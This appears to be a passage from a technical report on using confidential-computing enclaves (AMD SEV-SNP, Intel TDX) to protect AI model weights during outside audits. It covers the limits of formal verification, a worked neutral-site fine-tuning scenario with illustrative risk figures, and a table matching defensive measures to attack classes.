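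Researchers modeled AMD's published specification in about 1,360 lines of code and listed 23 security properties that it should have. For each property, a program searched for a counterexample, such as one virtual machine being able to use another's memory page. All 14 confidentiality and all seven integrity properties held in the model. One of the two availability properties failed because a host can refuse to run a virtual machine, and AMD doesn't promise to prevent that. The checks took about 37 seconds in total.

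Weerasena and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as proving the platform's confidentiality and integrity guarantees. Their model covers commands and states, not the circuits that carry them out, so it couldn't have revealed StackWarp or CacheWarp. It assumes the cloud company has set up the platform correctly, whereas RMPocalypse and Fabricked work by interfering with start-up. It also leaves out AMD's version of Trusted I/O.

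The model can differ substantially from a real chip, for example in how it treats old data. One verified property is that a memory page's version number can only go up, which prevents replay of old data. DDRop works on real SEV-SNP servers because their memory has no such protection against someone with an interposer.

This work is still useful because it can catch mistakes in a specification cheaply, before anyone builds a chip. To rule out more of the published attacks, AMD would have to extend the proofs to its firmware and circuits, a much larger job.

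### An example: fine-tuning at a neutral site

Suppose a developer lets an auditor fine-tune a 1,000-gigabyte model, the size used in the earlier examples, at a site run by a neutral non-profit. Eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs have about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 in total. That leaves 464 gigabytes beyond the weights, which is too little for full fine-tuning but might be enough for LoRA.

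The developer chooses an Intel server, because TDX offers the cryptographic integrity setting. The parties then take these steps:

1. **Securing the server.** The developer buys the server directly from the manufacturer. Its technician checks the memory modules, updates the firmware, turns off SMT and seals the case. The non-profit puts the server in a locked cage, with cameras that both the developer and the auditor can watch.
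2. **Preparing the software.** Both parties build the same small image and agree on the limits within which the auditor may change settings. An outside company tests it. If this takes as long as the WhatsApp review, it adds 12 weeks, but later audits can reuse most of the image.
3. **Releasing the key.** The developer encrypts the weights with a new key. Its key server accepts only this server's processor number, connects for a few minutes and logs the release. The enclave erases the key after decrypting the weights.
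4. **Running the audit.** The adapters stay inside the enclave, and a hardware cap limits the results that leave to 1 megabyte a day. A two-week job might take three weeks, based on the slowest LoRA result in Tinfoil's tests.
5. **Clearing up.** The developer takes back the server and its disks, so the host has no encrypted copy left unless it made one during the audit.

Encrypting the links between GPUs causes part of the delay. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown they measured in training to this encryption. Turning it off would save time but expose gradients to anyone who tapped the links.

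An insider could still break the seal, fit an interposer and work with an administrator, and a government could force the non-profit to help. An unreported flaw could let the host into the enclave using software alone. The auditor could work with the host and send it data through a hidden timing signal that the output cap doesn't cover. The developer could reduce some of these risks by running the hypervisor itself, but the auditor would then rely on the enclave to keep its tests secret from the developer.

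The earlier invented figures for an outside site can give a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the guarding lowers the chance of an attacker gaining control from 20% to 5%, and the other measures lower the chance of the enclave then failing from 50% to 30%:

| Protection at the neutral site | Attacker gains control | Enclave then fails | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enclave | 20% | 50% | 10% |
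| All of today's measures | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Today's measures and memory with a counter tree | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

With all of today's measures, the same audit in the developer's own data centre would carry a 0.6% risk, because an attacker would have only a 2% chance of gaining control there. In this example, guarding the server reduces the risk more than any other change, including the new memory.

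### Which measures stop which attacks

| Measure | Flaws used by host software | Watching memory use | Interposers | Forged or borrowed reports | Hostile audit code | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded server with one customer | No | Stops other customers only | Makes fitting one harder | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's key server with a list of processors | No | No | No | Stops most, unless the thief has a listed processor's key | No | Yes |
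| Firmware updates | Stop known flaws | Stop a few methods | No | Stop some | No | Yes |
| SMT off | Stops StackWarp | Stops leaks between threads | No | No | No | Yes |
| Code that uses memory in a fixed pattern | No | Protects that code | No | No | No | Yes, if someone writes it |
| Complete measurement and reproducible builds | Stop tampering with settings | No | No | No | Make hidden code easier to find | Yes, but difficult |
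| Independent testing | Finds some mistakes | Finds some leaks | No | Finds faulty checks | Finds some | Yes |
| Cap on output | No | No | No | No | Limits the loss | Yes |
| TDX cryptographic integrity | No | No | Stops some tampering | No | No | Yes |
| Memory with a counter tree | No | No | Stops dictionaries and replay, but addresses stay visible | Stops key theft by dictionary | No | No |
| GPU report tied to one virtual machine | No | No | No | Stops borrowed GPU reports | No | Not reliably |
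| Second signature from the data centre's owner | No | No | No | Stops most, if the owner is honest | No | Prototype for TDX |
| Open root of trust | May prevent some start-up flaws | No | No | May prevent some key theft | No | In some products |
| Formal verification | Finds errors in the design | No | No | No | No | For simplified models |
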